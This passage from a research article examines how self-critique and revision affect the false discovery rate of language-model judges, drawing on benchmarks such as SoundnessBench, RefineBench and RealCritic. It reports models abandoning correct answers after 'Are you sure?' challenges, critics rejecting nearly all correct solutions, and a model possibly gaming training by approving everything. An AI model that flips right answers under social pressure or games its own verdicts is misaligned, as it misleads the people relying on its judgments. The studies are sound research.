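| Does ZAP70's activity vary with that of genes in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | none | – | – |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

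The first test found nothing, so it halved the evidence. The second test would have been significant on its own at the 10% level, but the product was still below 10, so POPPER continued. After the fourth test the product was 30.78, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis. The third test produced no p-value, but the product equals 30.78 only if that test counted as another factor of 0.5. Without that factor, the product would have been about 61, and the hypothesis would still have passed.

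This protection makes a single result count for less. With κ = 1/2, a single test reaches the threshold only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. Huang and colleagues also ran POPPER with Fisher's method in place of e-values. Fisher's method is an older way of combining p-values that assumes the tests are independent and doesn't allow for optional stopping. With it, POPPER's TPR on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 58% to 80%, but its FPR rose from 8% to 26% and the calculated FDR from 26% to 45%.

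Limiting the FPR still does not limit the FDR, because if every hypothesis tested is false, every discovery is false too. Huang and colleagues note that an additional procedure, e-BH, could control the FDR by using the e-values from many hypotheses, but they leave this to future work.

#### Why rereading an argument doesn't count

The guarantee requires each test to be valid, and its result must not already be settled by what the system has seen. To meet the second condition, POPPER's design agent chooses each experiment from the names and descriptions of the data tables, without seeing the data. To be valid, an experiment must test something that follows from the main hypothesis. Without POPPER's relevance check, the FPR on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 34% instead of 8%, although the e-value calculation was the same.

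A model that rereads its own argument meets neither condition. Its confidence score is not an e-value unless someone has shown, on claims known to be false, that the score averages at most 1. Even with a valid e-value, counting the same evidence twice breaks the guarantee. Suppose that when a claim is false, an e-value is 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The product of two independent e-values like this reaches 100 only 1% of the time, the most the guarantee allows for that threshold. If the second repeats the first, the product reaches 100 in 10% of cases, ten times the permitted rate.

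## The opposing case: critique makes models reject or abstain

All three explanations describe a model that accepts claims too readily, but several experiments have found the opposite. A model prompted to find faults usually reports some, whether or not they exist, and then rejects or abandons correct answers. On this view, critique raises the acceptance threshold, which is the amount of apparent support a claim needs before a judge accepts it.

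A higher threshold normally lowers the FDR. The earlier judge gives true claims an average score of 8 and false ones an average of 6. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its FDR was 4.4% at a threshold of 8. At a threshold of 9, it accepts 15.9% of true claims and 0.13% of false ones, so the FDR falls to 0.8%, but the judge rejects about five in six true claims.

Objections unrelated to whether a claim is true leave the FDR unchanged, as random abstention does, because they reduce t and f by the same factor. Critique can therefore make a model reject far more claims without making the accepted ones more reliable.

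### GPT-4 rejects correct solutions

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. It used GPT-4 as solver, verifier and critic on four tasks where a program can check every answer. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and in graph colouring it has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two tasks are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "succumb". The refinement loop stopped when the verifier approved an answer or after 15 rounds.

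The table gives accuracy on 100 problems per task. In the last two columns, a sound verifier, a program that makes no mistakes, gives the verdicts instead of GPT-4.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 verifies | Sound verifier reports the first error | Sound verifier, up to 15 attempts without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
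| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The drop was clear in graph colouring, but only two or four problems in the other two tasks. To find the cause, Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed solutions. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

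| Task | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions accepted (FPR) | Correct solutions rejected | FDR (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 3,071 | 1,029 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 382 | 118 | 6.5% | 95.8% | 83% |
| Blocksworld | 345 | 155 | 18.6% | 15.5% | 33% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 397 | 103 | 0.5% | 97.1% | 40% |

(The published overall accuracy for Blocksworld is 71.8%, but these counts imply 82.4%.)

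In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution, so the loop discarded right answers and moved on to worse ones, often until it ran out of rounds. A verifier that accepted correct answers would at least have preserved the accuracy of the first attempt.

GPT-4 invented many of its criticisms. In graph colouring, it cited connections that didn't exist and colours that the points didn't have. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. It made this error on at least 2.5% of the correct expressions, so the error explains only a small part of the wrongful rejections.

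GPT-4 accepted only 30 of the 500 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong, an FDR of 83%. Accepting every colouring would have given a lower FDR, because 76% of all the colourings were wrong. With so few acceptances, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that rejecting most colourings made GPT-4's acceptances more reliable.

If verdicts were independent and the FPR were 6.5%, 15 rounds of wrong colourings would still lead to at least one false approval on about 64% of problems. The FPR for Blocksworld is 18.6%, far below the 84% that Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023, but their figure covers only final plans, which their stopping rule had selected.

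The sound verifier raised accuracy on every task, and much of the gain remained when GPT-4 tried again without feedback. As in the 2023 experiment, the extra attempts and the reliable signal to stop seem to have mattered more than the content of the criticism. Even in Blocksworld, retrying with that signal added 28 percentage points, and feedback about the first error added another 19.

GPT-4 is a very old model, so these error rates are mainly of historical interest. A slightly later test in *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, found no collapse. When GPT-4o was asked to recheck its answers against the clues without knowing the correct solution, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.0% after one check, then fell to 32.1% after a second.

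### What happens after "Are you sure?"

Challenging a model can make it abandon a correct answer, even when the challenge contains no criticism. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, they asked "Are you sure?" and had the model choose again. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one challenge and stayed low over ten rounds. Laban and colleagues found a similar decline in their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, which also challenged models to reconsider.

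One question was why Canada is part of the UK. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the option that Canada is independent, but after the challenge it apologised and switched to the option that Canada is part of the UK.

GPT-3.5 began every reply to the challenge with an apology. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the original question instead, 44% of replies began that way, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.2% over ten rounds. A prompt that asked for relevant facts removed the apologies and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.7%. Further prompting therefore helped slightly when the wording didn't suggest that the first answer was wrong.

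This experiment supports the claim that challenges make models abandon answers, but not that they lower the FDR. GPT-3.5 could keep its earlier answer, but it had to choose one of the options each time, so abandoning a right answer meant choosing a wrong one. If we count every final choice as an accepted claim, the FDR rose from about 30% to 55%. Abandoning answers can protect against false claims only if the model can reject a claim or abstain without replacing it.

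### How much depends on the wording

If asking models to find problems pushes them to reject their answers, a neutral request should do less damage. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) compared three wordings of the review request on six sets of questions. The first, taken from the 2023 self-correction experiments by Huang and colleagues, told the model to find problems with its answer. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided such words and asked the model to verify whether it had given the most appropriate answer.

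They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before review | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

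The paper's title overstates these results. Neutral wording improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over no review, so its main benefit was avoiding the loss of accuracy caused by "find problems". That instruction didn't lower accuracy in every model, though. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a newer model family, improved from 73.7% to 82.8% when told to find problems, and to 85.4% with the neutral wording.

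Temperature affected GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3.5 gave its verdict before its reasons, so one unlucky word choice could reverse the verdict. GPT-4 gave its reasons first, which left little room for chance in the verdict.

A newer paper, *Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026), goes further and argues that a prompt such as "find problems with this document" nearly always produces criticism, even of a good document. The paper doesn't count how many criticisms were false, but it does measure how revision affected the documents. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, criticised and revised three business documents 15 times. A panel of language-model judges ranked the results far below the first drafts, and one policy had shrunk from 331 words to 137.

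This damage may be decreasing as models improve. On programming problems with hidden tests, Haiku 3.5 solved 38% without critique and 35% with it, while the newer Haiku 4.5 solved 60% and 61%. These differences are only a few problems out of 150, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but the results show no sign that critique still harms the newer model.

SHL0MS also argues that models almost never decline to make changes. But in *RefineBench* (2025), which tests how well models revise their answers, most models stopped after three or four rounds on average, even though the best score was still below 32%. Those models were not critical enough of their answers.

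### Harsher prompts for research proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one prompt can also make newer models far too strict. The benchmark contains 1,099 research proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Twelve models had to decide whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. The labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had rated 641 of the papers as methodologically sound and 458 as unsound.

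The standard prompt called for a structured assessment, while the harsh prompt called for a low rating unless the proposal was clearly strong and well justified. The FDRs below follow from the published error rates.

| Model | FPR, standard | TPR, standard | FDR, standard | FPR, harsh | TPR, harsh | FDR, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 25% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
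| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 35% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 32% | 5.6% | 18.8% | 18% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 86.2% | 84.6% | 42% | 49.7% | 47.0% | 43% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 37% | 19.9% | 36.2% | 28% |

The average FPR fell by almost three quarters, but the FDR fell only from 37% to 28% because the models also rejected most of the sound proposals. The FDR fell for ten of the 12 models and rose slightly for Kimi. GPT-5.4 accepted nothing, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini accepted one proposal, which was sound. In the pipeline of *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, however, GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, while two other models became too conservative. A model's strictness therefore depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

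The best threshold also differs between models. The harsh prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6's overall classification score but made GPT-5.4 useless as a judge. GPT-5.4 can still recognise serious flaws. When Ho and colleagues paired 100 sound proposals with experiments that clearly didn't fit their hypotheses, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It struggled with subtler flaws, and telling it to be strict doesn't explain how to find them.

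The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen whole papers, including the results. But the pattern was similar on 327 proposals that machine-learning researchers labelled from the proposal alone. A bigger limitation is that each model judged each proposal only once, so *SoundnessBench* shows the effect of asking for strictness, which may differ from the effect of having a model criticise its own earlier verdict.

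### A second check on accepted claims only

Critique can lower the FDR more efficiently when it looks for specific errors and can only withdraw an acceptance. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) used this design to label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, an open-source organisation, discussed whether projects were succeeding. GPT-4o first decided whether each email discussed any of six themes, such as the quality of mentoring. In a second call, GPT-4o reread the email along with the reason for each positive label, and confirmed or withdrew the label.

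A human audit of 60 positive labels per theme found that 8% to 54% were wrong, depending on the theme. This share is a false discovery rate, though the paper calls it a false-positive rate. The critic reviewed the four themes with the most errors. The figures after review follow from the paper's measures of how well the critic detected wrong labels.

| Theme | FDR before review | FDR after review | True labels lost |
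|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 9% | 3 of 44 |
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 19% | 7 of 28 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 9% | 0 of 48 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 19% | 2 of 32 |

Across these four themes, the critic removed 76% of the false labels and 8% of the true ones. The harsh prompt in *SoundnessBench* reduced false acceptances by a similar share, 73%, but it also reduced true acceptances by 61%. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the email critic probably removed a smaller share of true labels because it had a short list of known errors to look for, while the harsh prompt was only an instruction to be more cautious.

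Even this critic tended to find too many faults. A label is correct if any one reason for it holds, but the critic often withdrew labels because one of several reasons was bad. Dunivin and colleagues had to state twice in the prompt that a single error doesn't cancel a valid reason, which reduced the wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them.

The rates after review are probably too favourable, because the researchers tested the critic on the same audit they used to develop its instructions. They also tested the whole process on 150 randomly chosen emails. For mentor engagement, the F1 score rose from 0.55 to 0.79 (F1 combines precision with the share of true labels found). But that estimate reuses some of the audited labels, so it isn't fully independent either.

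The design avoids the main danger of looping until approval, because a rejected label is never reconsidered. But it can't recover a true label that the first pass missed, so the researchers recommend making the first pass inclusive and using the critic to remove errors.

### What abstention costs

A judge can also abstain by answering "uncertain", which reduces coverage, the share of claims that get a definite verdict. Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true, and a judge accepts 40 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones and rejects the rest. Its FDR is 20%. If it switches to "uncertain" on 12 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones it had accepted, the FDR falls to 2/30, or 6.7%, and coverage falls from 100% to 80%.

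If nobody reviews the uncertain claims, the judge loses 12 true discoveries to avoid 8 false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a true acceptance does good. If a person reviews the 20 uncertain claims without error, that person recovers the 12 true ones and the FDR falls further, to 2/42, or 4.8%. The drawback is then the time needed for 20 reviews.

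Abstaining is therefore often better than rejecting, because a rejected claim is usually dropped, while an uncertain one can go to someone who knows more. But if a judge abstains on most claims, that person has to judge most of them.

### Strict at first, lenient after revision

Much of this evidence is compatible with refinement raising the FDR. A judge may be strict when a prompt asks for faults and still become lenient once the claim has been revised to address them. For example, a critic might object that a claim ignores differences between age groups. If the revised claim mentions those differences, the objection no longer applies, but the claim may still be false.

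Suppose a strict judge accepts 36% of true claims and 20% of false ones, as the average model did under the harsh prompt in *SoundnessBench*. From 50 true and 50 false claims, it accepts 18 true and 10 false ones, for an FDR of 36%. The other 72 claims are then revised to answer the criticism, which doesn't change whether any of them is true. If the judge now accepts a random half of these, its total rises to 34 true and 30 false claims, and the FDR rises to 47%. This is slightly worse than the 45% expected from the standard prompt on the same claims without any revision.

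The approval rate after revision is hypothetical, but SHL0MS found a similar pattern when judges compared drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised a design for a notification system 50 times. In each round, three new judges who had not seen earlier rounds ranked the current version, a revision and a mixture of the two. The judges preferred a changed version in 44 of the 50 rounds. Yet all seven judges who compared the final document with the results of four simpler methods ranked it last.

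The judges were language models ranking documents by quality, so this experiment can't show that false claims became more acceptable. The outcome also depended on how freely the text could grow. When the task was a pitch with a 500-word limit and a fixed list of facts, the same method stopped after ten rounds, and its document ranked first.

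## The conditional view: refinement helps when the feedback is accurate

On a third view, revision helps when the feedback is accurate and does damage when it isn't. The evidence comes mostly from research on reasoning, which measures whether final answers are right. None of the experiments below counted false acceptances, so applying their results to the FDR requires further assumptions.

### Early gains that relied on the correct answer

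GPT-3.5's results on CommonSenseQA showed that revision can look helpful only because researchers use the correct label to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4 on GSM8K and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy after up to two rounds of revision.

| Test | Model | First answer | Label decides when to stop | Model decides, two rounds |
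|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4 | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the label and fell in every row without it. The GPT-4 figures are based on 200 questions per test and the HotpotQA figures on 100, so the small differences in these figures mean little.

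The label can produce a gain even if the model learns nothing from its own criticism. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. This would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual score with the label was 89.7%.

Without the label, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse.

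Huang and colleagues also criticised some earlier studies for giving the model fuller instructions when it revised than when it wrote the first draft. They reran a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model must write a text that includes certain words. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put better instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

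Other studies did not account for the extra model calls. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Kamoi and colleagues applied similar tests to the literature up to May 2024. They call a comparison fair if the first answer is the best the model can produce with the information available to the corrector. By that standard, they found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only its own prompted feedback. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as lists whose items the model can check one by one. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, or after training on many examples.

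They conclude that feedback is the bottleneck, because models can usually revise well once they have a reliable account of what is wrong. In their checklist for future research, they recommend measuring the feedback directly, for example by how accurately it detects errors. Few of the studies below do this.

### The two-rate model

A simple model shows how one critic can help on some tasks and do harm on others. Let a be the current accuracy, p the chance that a right answer stays right after a round of revision, and q the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The accuracy after the round is

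a′ = a·p + (1 − a)·q

This is the earlier formula for the base rate in a revised-claim loop, written in terms of the right answers that survive instead of those that revision spoils. The new step is to apply it repeatedly. Accuracy stops changing when a′ = a, which happens at

a* = q / (1 − p + q)

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation gives a′ − a* = (p − q)(a − a*), so each round multiplies the distance to the limit by p − q.

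Suppose p = 0.95 and q = 0.10. Accuracy then approaches 0.10/0.15, or 67%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round and 73% after five, while a model that starts at 50% rises to 52.5% after one round and 59% after five. The feedback is equally good in both cases, but the stronger model starts with more right answers that refinement can make wrong.

The model also helps interpret GPT-3.5's results on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round and rose to 41.8% in the second. If p and q were the same in both rounds, p was about 36% and q about 46%, so a right answer was less likely to be right after review than a wrong one. A review that pushes GPT-3.5 to pick a different option, whatever its first choice, would have this effect. Huang and colleagues suspected this was happening, because the wrong options on this test often look relevant.

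Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested whether the two rates can predict accuracy over several rounds. They estimated p and q from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with the measured accuracy over five rounds. The tests covered eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

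The predicted and measured curves look close, but no statistic measures how well they fit. A more demanding test artificially varied the starting accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 0% to 100%. Accuracy converged to about the same value from every starting point, as the formula predicts.

The prompt in these experiments repeated the question and showed the model its last answer, so the experiments tested repeated answering more than criticism. When Yang and colleagues used the prompt "Are you sure?" instead, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower limit. They say their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". This goes too far, because the limit depends on p and q, and a different prompt or further training can change both.

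Treating q as constant is also risky over many rounds. Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Half of its errors are slips that it fixes in the first round, and the other half are misunderstandings that it never fixes. The first round raises accuracy to 80%, so q appears to be 50%, and the formula predicts 90% after the next round and eventually 100%. But accuracy stays at 80% because only the misunderstandings are left.

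### From accuracy to false discoveries

If a question-answering system always gives an answer and asserts every final answer as true, its FDR is 1 minus its accuracy. On that assumption, two rounds of unaided revision raised GPT-3.5's FDR on CommonSenseQA from 24% to 58%.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower FDR when a judge filters the answers, because the FDR then also depends on the judge's ratio f/t. In the example above, five rounds raise accuracy from 50% to 59%, which raises the odds of a right answer from 1 to about 1.46. The FDR falls only if f/t grows by less than 46%. The ratio may well grow by more, since revision tends to remove the errors that are easiest to see. In the logic-program loop, for instance, revision eliminated most of the programs that failed to compile but not those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

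Accuracy and the FDR also depend on different abilities of the critic. Suppose the model keeps an answer that the critic approves and replaces one that it rejects, and that a replacement is right with probability r. A right answer survives if the critic approves it, or if the critic rejects it and the replacement is also right. A wrong answer becomes right only if the critic rejects it and the replacement is right. So

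p = t + (1 − t)r and q = (1 − f)r

Putting these into the formula for the limit gives

a* / (1 − a*) = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − f) / (1 − t)]

Long-run accuracy depends on how much more often the critic rejects wrong answers than right ones, while the FDR after filtering depends on which answers it approves. The table compares two hypothetical critics, assuming half of the first answers are right and r = 0.5.

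| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (t) | 99% | 50% |
| Wrong answers approved (f) | 80% | 5% |
| FDR if the critic only filters first answers | 45% | 9% |
| Accuracy after five rounds of revision | 69% | 65% |
| Accuracy in the long run | 95% | 66% |

The lenient critic guides revision well because it almost never rejects a right answer, though it is nearly useless as a filter. The strict critic is a good filter, but it keeps returning right answers for revision, which makes it a poor guide. Improved accuracy therefore doesn't show that the critic's approval is strong evidence that an answer is right. The 95% figure is optimistic because it assumes that a critic that misses an error in one round is no less likely to catch it in the next.

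### RefineBench: near-perfect results with the marking scheme

*RefineBench* separates the ability to find a fault from the ability to fix it. It contains 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, marks every item as met. The models wrote up to five successive answers. In the unguided condition, they received no feedback and could stop at any point. In the guided condition, they received a list of the checklist items their last answer had failed.

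| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, unguided | Fifth answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Across all 34 models, the average unguided change ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. It was +1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.1 for DeepSeek-R1 (the rounded scores in the table suggest −0.2). Some gains in single domains were larger, such as 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 on law.

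A change near zero could mean that a model corrects as many answers as it spoils, or that it changes very few. For DeepSeek-R1, it seems more likely that few answers changed. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer, and in later rounds it mostly confirmed what it had already written.

Two further conditions support the view that finding faults is harder than fixing them. When models received feedback on only half of the checklist items, they fixed the faults it named but still struggled with the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist but wasn't told which items it had failed, its score rose to 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% by the fifth answer.

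But guided feedback in *RefineBench* is an unusually strong form of help, because it contains part of the marking scheme. For most problems, *RefineBench* built the checklist from a reference answer, and the grader used the same checklist to mark the revision. Reference-based feedback in the Yoruba translation experiments had a similar advantage. By the standard of Kamoi and colleagues, a fair comparison would also show the model the checklist before its first answer. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether some of the gain comes from seeing the grading criteria rather than from better detection of errors.

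The strict scoring also makes the models look worse than they are. An answer with an independent 89% chance of meeting each of ten items would pass only 31% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score doesn't imply an FDR of 69%, because an essay can fail the checklist by omitting one expected point without making a false claim.

The newest models in *RefineBench* are from 2025, so current models may do better without guidance. But the gap between guided and unguided results was so large that a modest improvement in self-criticism would close little of it.

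### RealCritic: repairs and damage counted separately

A critic can correctly say that an answer is wrong and still give a useless explanation. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people assess critiques from an earlier benchmark that scored only the verdict. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of the critiques, but about a third of those were low quality. *RealCritic* therefore scores a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right.

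Six models answered questions from eight tests, then criticised and corrected their own answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points for five of them and rose by 3.3 points for o1-mini, the only model trained for long reasoning.

Most of the losses came from two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and the science part of MMLU. Without those two, the average change for the five models that lost points overall was between −2.4 and +0.2 points, and o1-mini's average gain was 12.9 points. But o1-mini lost 23 points on GPQA and 28 on MMLU. Each model's average therefore combines very different results, and "o1-mini can self-correct" is true only on some tests.

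Tang and colleagues also report how often revision corrected wrong answers and how often it spoiled right ones, so we can estimate p and q. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the published figures imply that o1-mini corrected 68 of its 84 wrong answers and spoiled 17 of its 179 right ones, so q was 81% and p was 91%. On College Math, it corrected 68 of 223 wrong answers and spoiled 1 of 56 right ones, so q was 30% and p was 98%.

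Some of these repairs may not be corrections of reasoning. On College Math, o1-mini's first answers scored 20.1%, while the other five models scored between 40.1% and 46.2%. Its first answers on ARC were also far worse than those of every other model, although it did best on the hardest mathematics test. A likely explanation is that the scoring program failed to read some of o1-mini's first answers, and the critique prompt led the model to state them more clearly. Revision can fix a problem like that only once. Without allowing for this, the two-rate formula predicts that o1-mini's accuracy on College Math would rise to 94%, about twice the best first-attempt score of any model tested.

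Over several rounds, the benefit of critique declined steadily for Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Large and a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B. It stayed about the same for the general version of Qwen2.5-72B, and o1-mini kept most of its early gains. These results don't give the FDR, because the benchmark doesn't record which corrected answers each model would have accepted as true.

### Refining several drafts and taking a vote

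The strongest recent result in favour of unaided refinement combines it with voting. In *Refining Over Resampling*, a model writes eight separate solutions to a mathematics problem, then refines each one over four rounds. In each round, it continues or rewrites the reasoning, criticises it and corrects it. The most common of the eight final answers is used as the overall answer.

The experiments used four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Compared with a vote among eight unrefined solutions, average accuracy over five tests rose by 4.5 to 12.5 percentage points. The largest single gain was on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%. If we count every winning answer as an accepted claim, the model's FDR on that test fell from 71% to 42%.

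But the method needs much more computing. Generating eight solutions and refining them through four rounds of three steps each takes 104 model calls, compared with 8 for the plain vote. The paper reports this difference but doesn't test a plain vote that uses the same amount of computing. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the debate method failed that comparison. A larger vote might not do as well as refinement here, since the paper also shows that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. But without the test, we can't tell how much refinement adds.

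Explicit criticism explains only a small part of the gain. When the corrector saw the reasoning but no critique, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 55.6% on MATH-500, so the critique added 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. The rest came from rewriting, extra attempts or both.

For some models at some depths, individual corrections did more harm than good. Voting can still improve in that case if revision makes the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, three right answers out of eight lose the vote if four of the wrong ones agree, but win if all five wrong answers differ. The refined answers remained varied, with more than one final answer for 80% to 97% of problems.

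A worked example in the paper shows how a right final answer can hide bad feedback. The task is to find an angle in an isosceles triangle, and the correct answer is 28°. The model's first solution uses the right equation, 124° + 2x = 180°. In the second round, the critic objects to the new reasoning and proposes an equation that gives −34°. The corrector then rebuilds the argument around the wrong pair of equal angles and still arrives at 28°.

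The paper presents this as its method's "key success mode", but the argument got worse while the answer stayed right. Every round still counts as a success when only accuracy is scored. The same revision would be a loss for a scientific claim, where the supporting argument matters as much as the conclusion.

### How tools change the two rates

A reliable tool can improve both rates. If a program fails a sound test, the program is wrong, so a loop that revises only after a failure never spoils a right answer, and p is 1. The tool also catches errors that the model would have missed, which raises q. With p = 1, the formula for accuracy after k rounds becomes

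a_k = 1 − (1 − q)^k (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the starting accuracy. This approaches 100% as long as q is above zero on every problem. In practice q can be tiny, which is why even a sound verifier left GPT-4 below 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC, a method they introduced in 2023, with and without tools. With tools, the model checks its mathematics by running code and its factual answers by searching the web. Kamoi and colleagues count this version as a successful and fair test of external feedback, but they list the version without tools among the negative results on the same kinds of questions. The model and general procedure were the same, so the difference supports the view that the source of the feedback matters more than the act of revising.

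The kind of tool affects what such a comparison shows. A code interpreter is useful only after the model has written some code, so it belongs in the feedback step, but a search engine could also have helped with the first answer. RARR, another method in the survey, searches the web only when it revises, so its gains show that searching helps, but not that revising an answer is better than searching before writing it. CRITIC avoided this problem on HotpotQA by allowing searches at both stages.

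A tool lowers the FDR only as far as its checks cover the claim. The programs in the study by Stroebl and colleagues passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, so f was above zero even though the checks were automated. For many scientific claims, no tool can check everything asserted. A web search can confirm that a cited paper exists, and code can confirm a calculation, but neither establishes that a gene variant causes a disease.

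### Training critics and correctors

Training can improve feedback where no tool is available. In most of the methods that Kamoi and colleagues survey, a model learns from examples of good criticism, often more than 100,000. SelFee, for example, used 178,000 pieces of feedback written by ChatGPT. A small trained critic can also guide a larger model. In REFINER, T5-base learned from 20,000 to 30,000 artificial examples and then criticised GPT-3.5's reasoning. RL4F trained its critic by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples to copy.

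If only the corrector receives training, the revised answers may be better than the first answers simply because a better model wrote them. For a fair comparison, Kamoi and colleagues recommend also training the model that writes the first answer.

Later methods train one model to do the whole job. *Refining Over Resampling* describes two of them. SCoRe (2024) uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to make a model better at correcting its own answers. ReVISE (2025) teaches a model to check its answer and then decide whether to stop or revise. Deciding well when to stop mainly protects p, and better correction mainly raises q.

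Training for reasoning also seems to help a little. In *RefineBench*, the version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length gained 1.4 points from unguided revision, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. The reasoning version started from a lower score, 16.0% against 20.9%, so its score had slightly more room to rise and less to fall.

Rewarding a model for right final answers doesn't necessarily make its approval more trustworthy. The easiest way for it to avoid spoiling right answers is to approve everything, which makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. Accuracy and the FDR then stay the same, but its approval carries no information. To prevent this, training has to reward the verdict as well as the answer, for example by penalising the model when it approves its own wrong answer.

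## Where the views part and which measurements separate them

All three explanations and both rival views are consistent with a change in the FDR after refinement, so measuring a change can't by itself show which is right. Their predictions differ on four questions. Does refinement make a judge more willing to accept claims, or worse at telling true ones from false ones? Does the harm come from judging a claim again or from rewriting it? Do a judge's errors repeat from round to round? Does the problem shrink in stronger models?

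### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory addresses the first question. It treats a judge as giving each claim a score and accepting the claim if the score passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas. For a judge that accepts claims, they are

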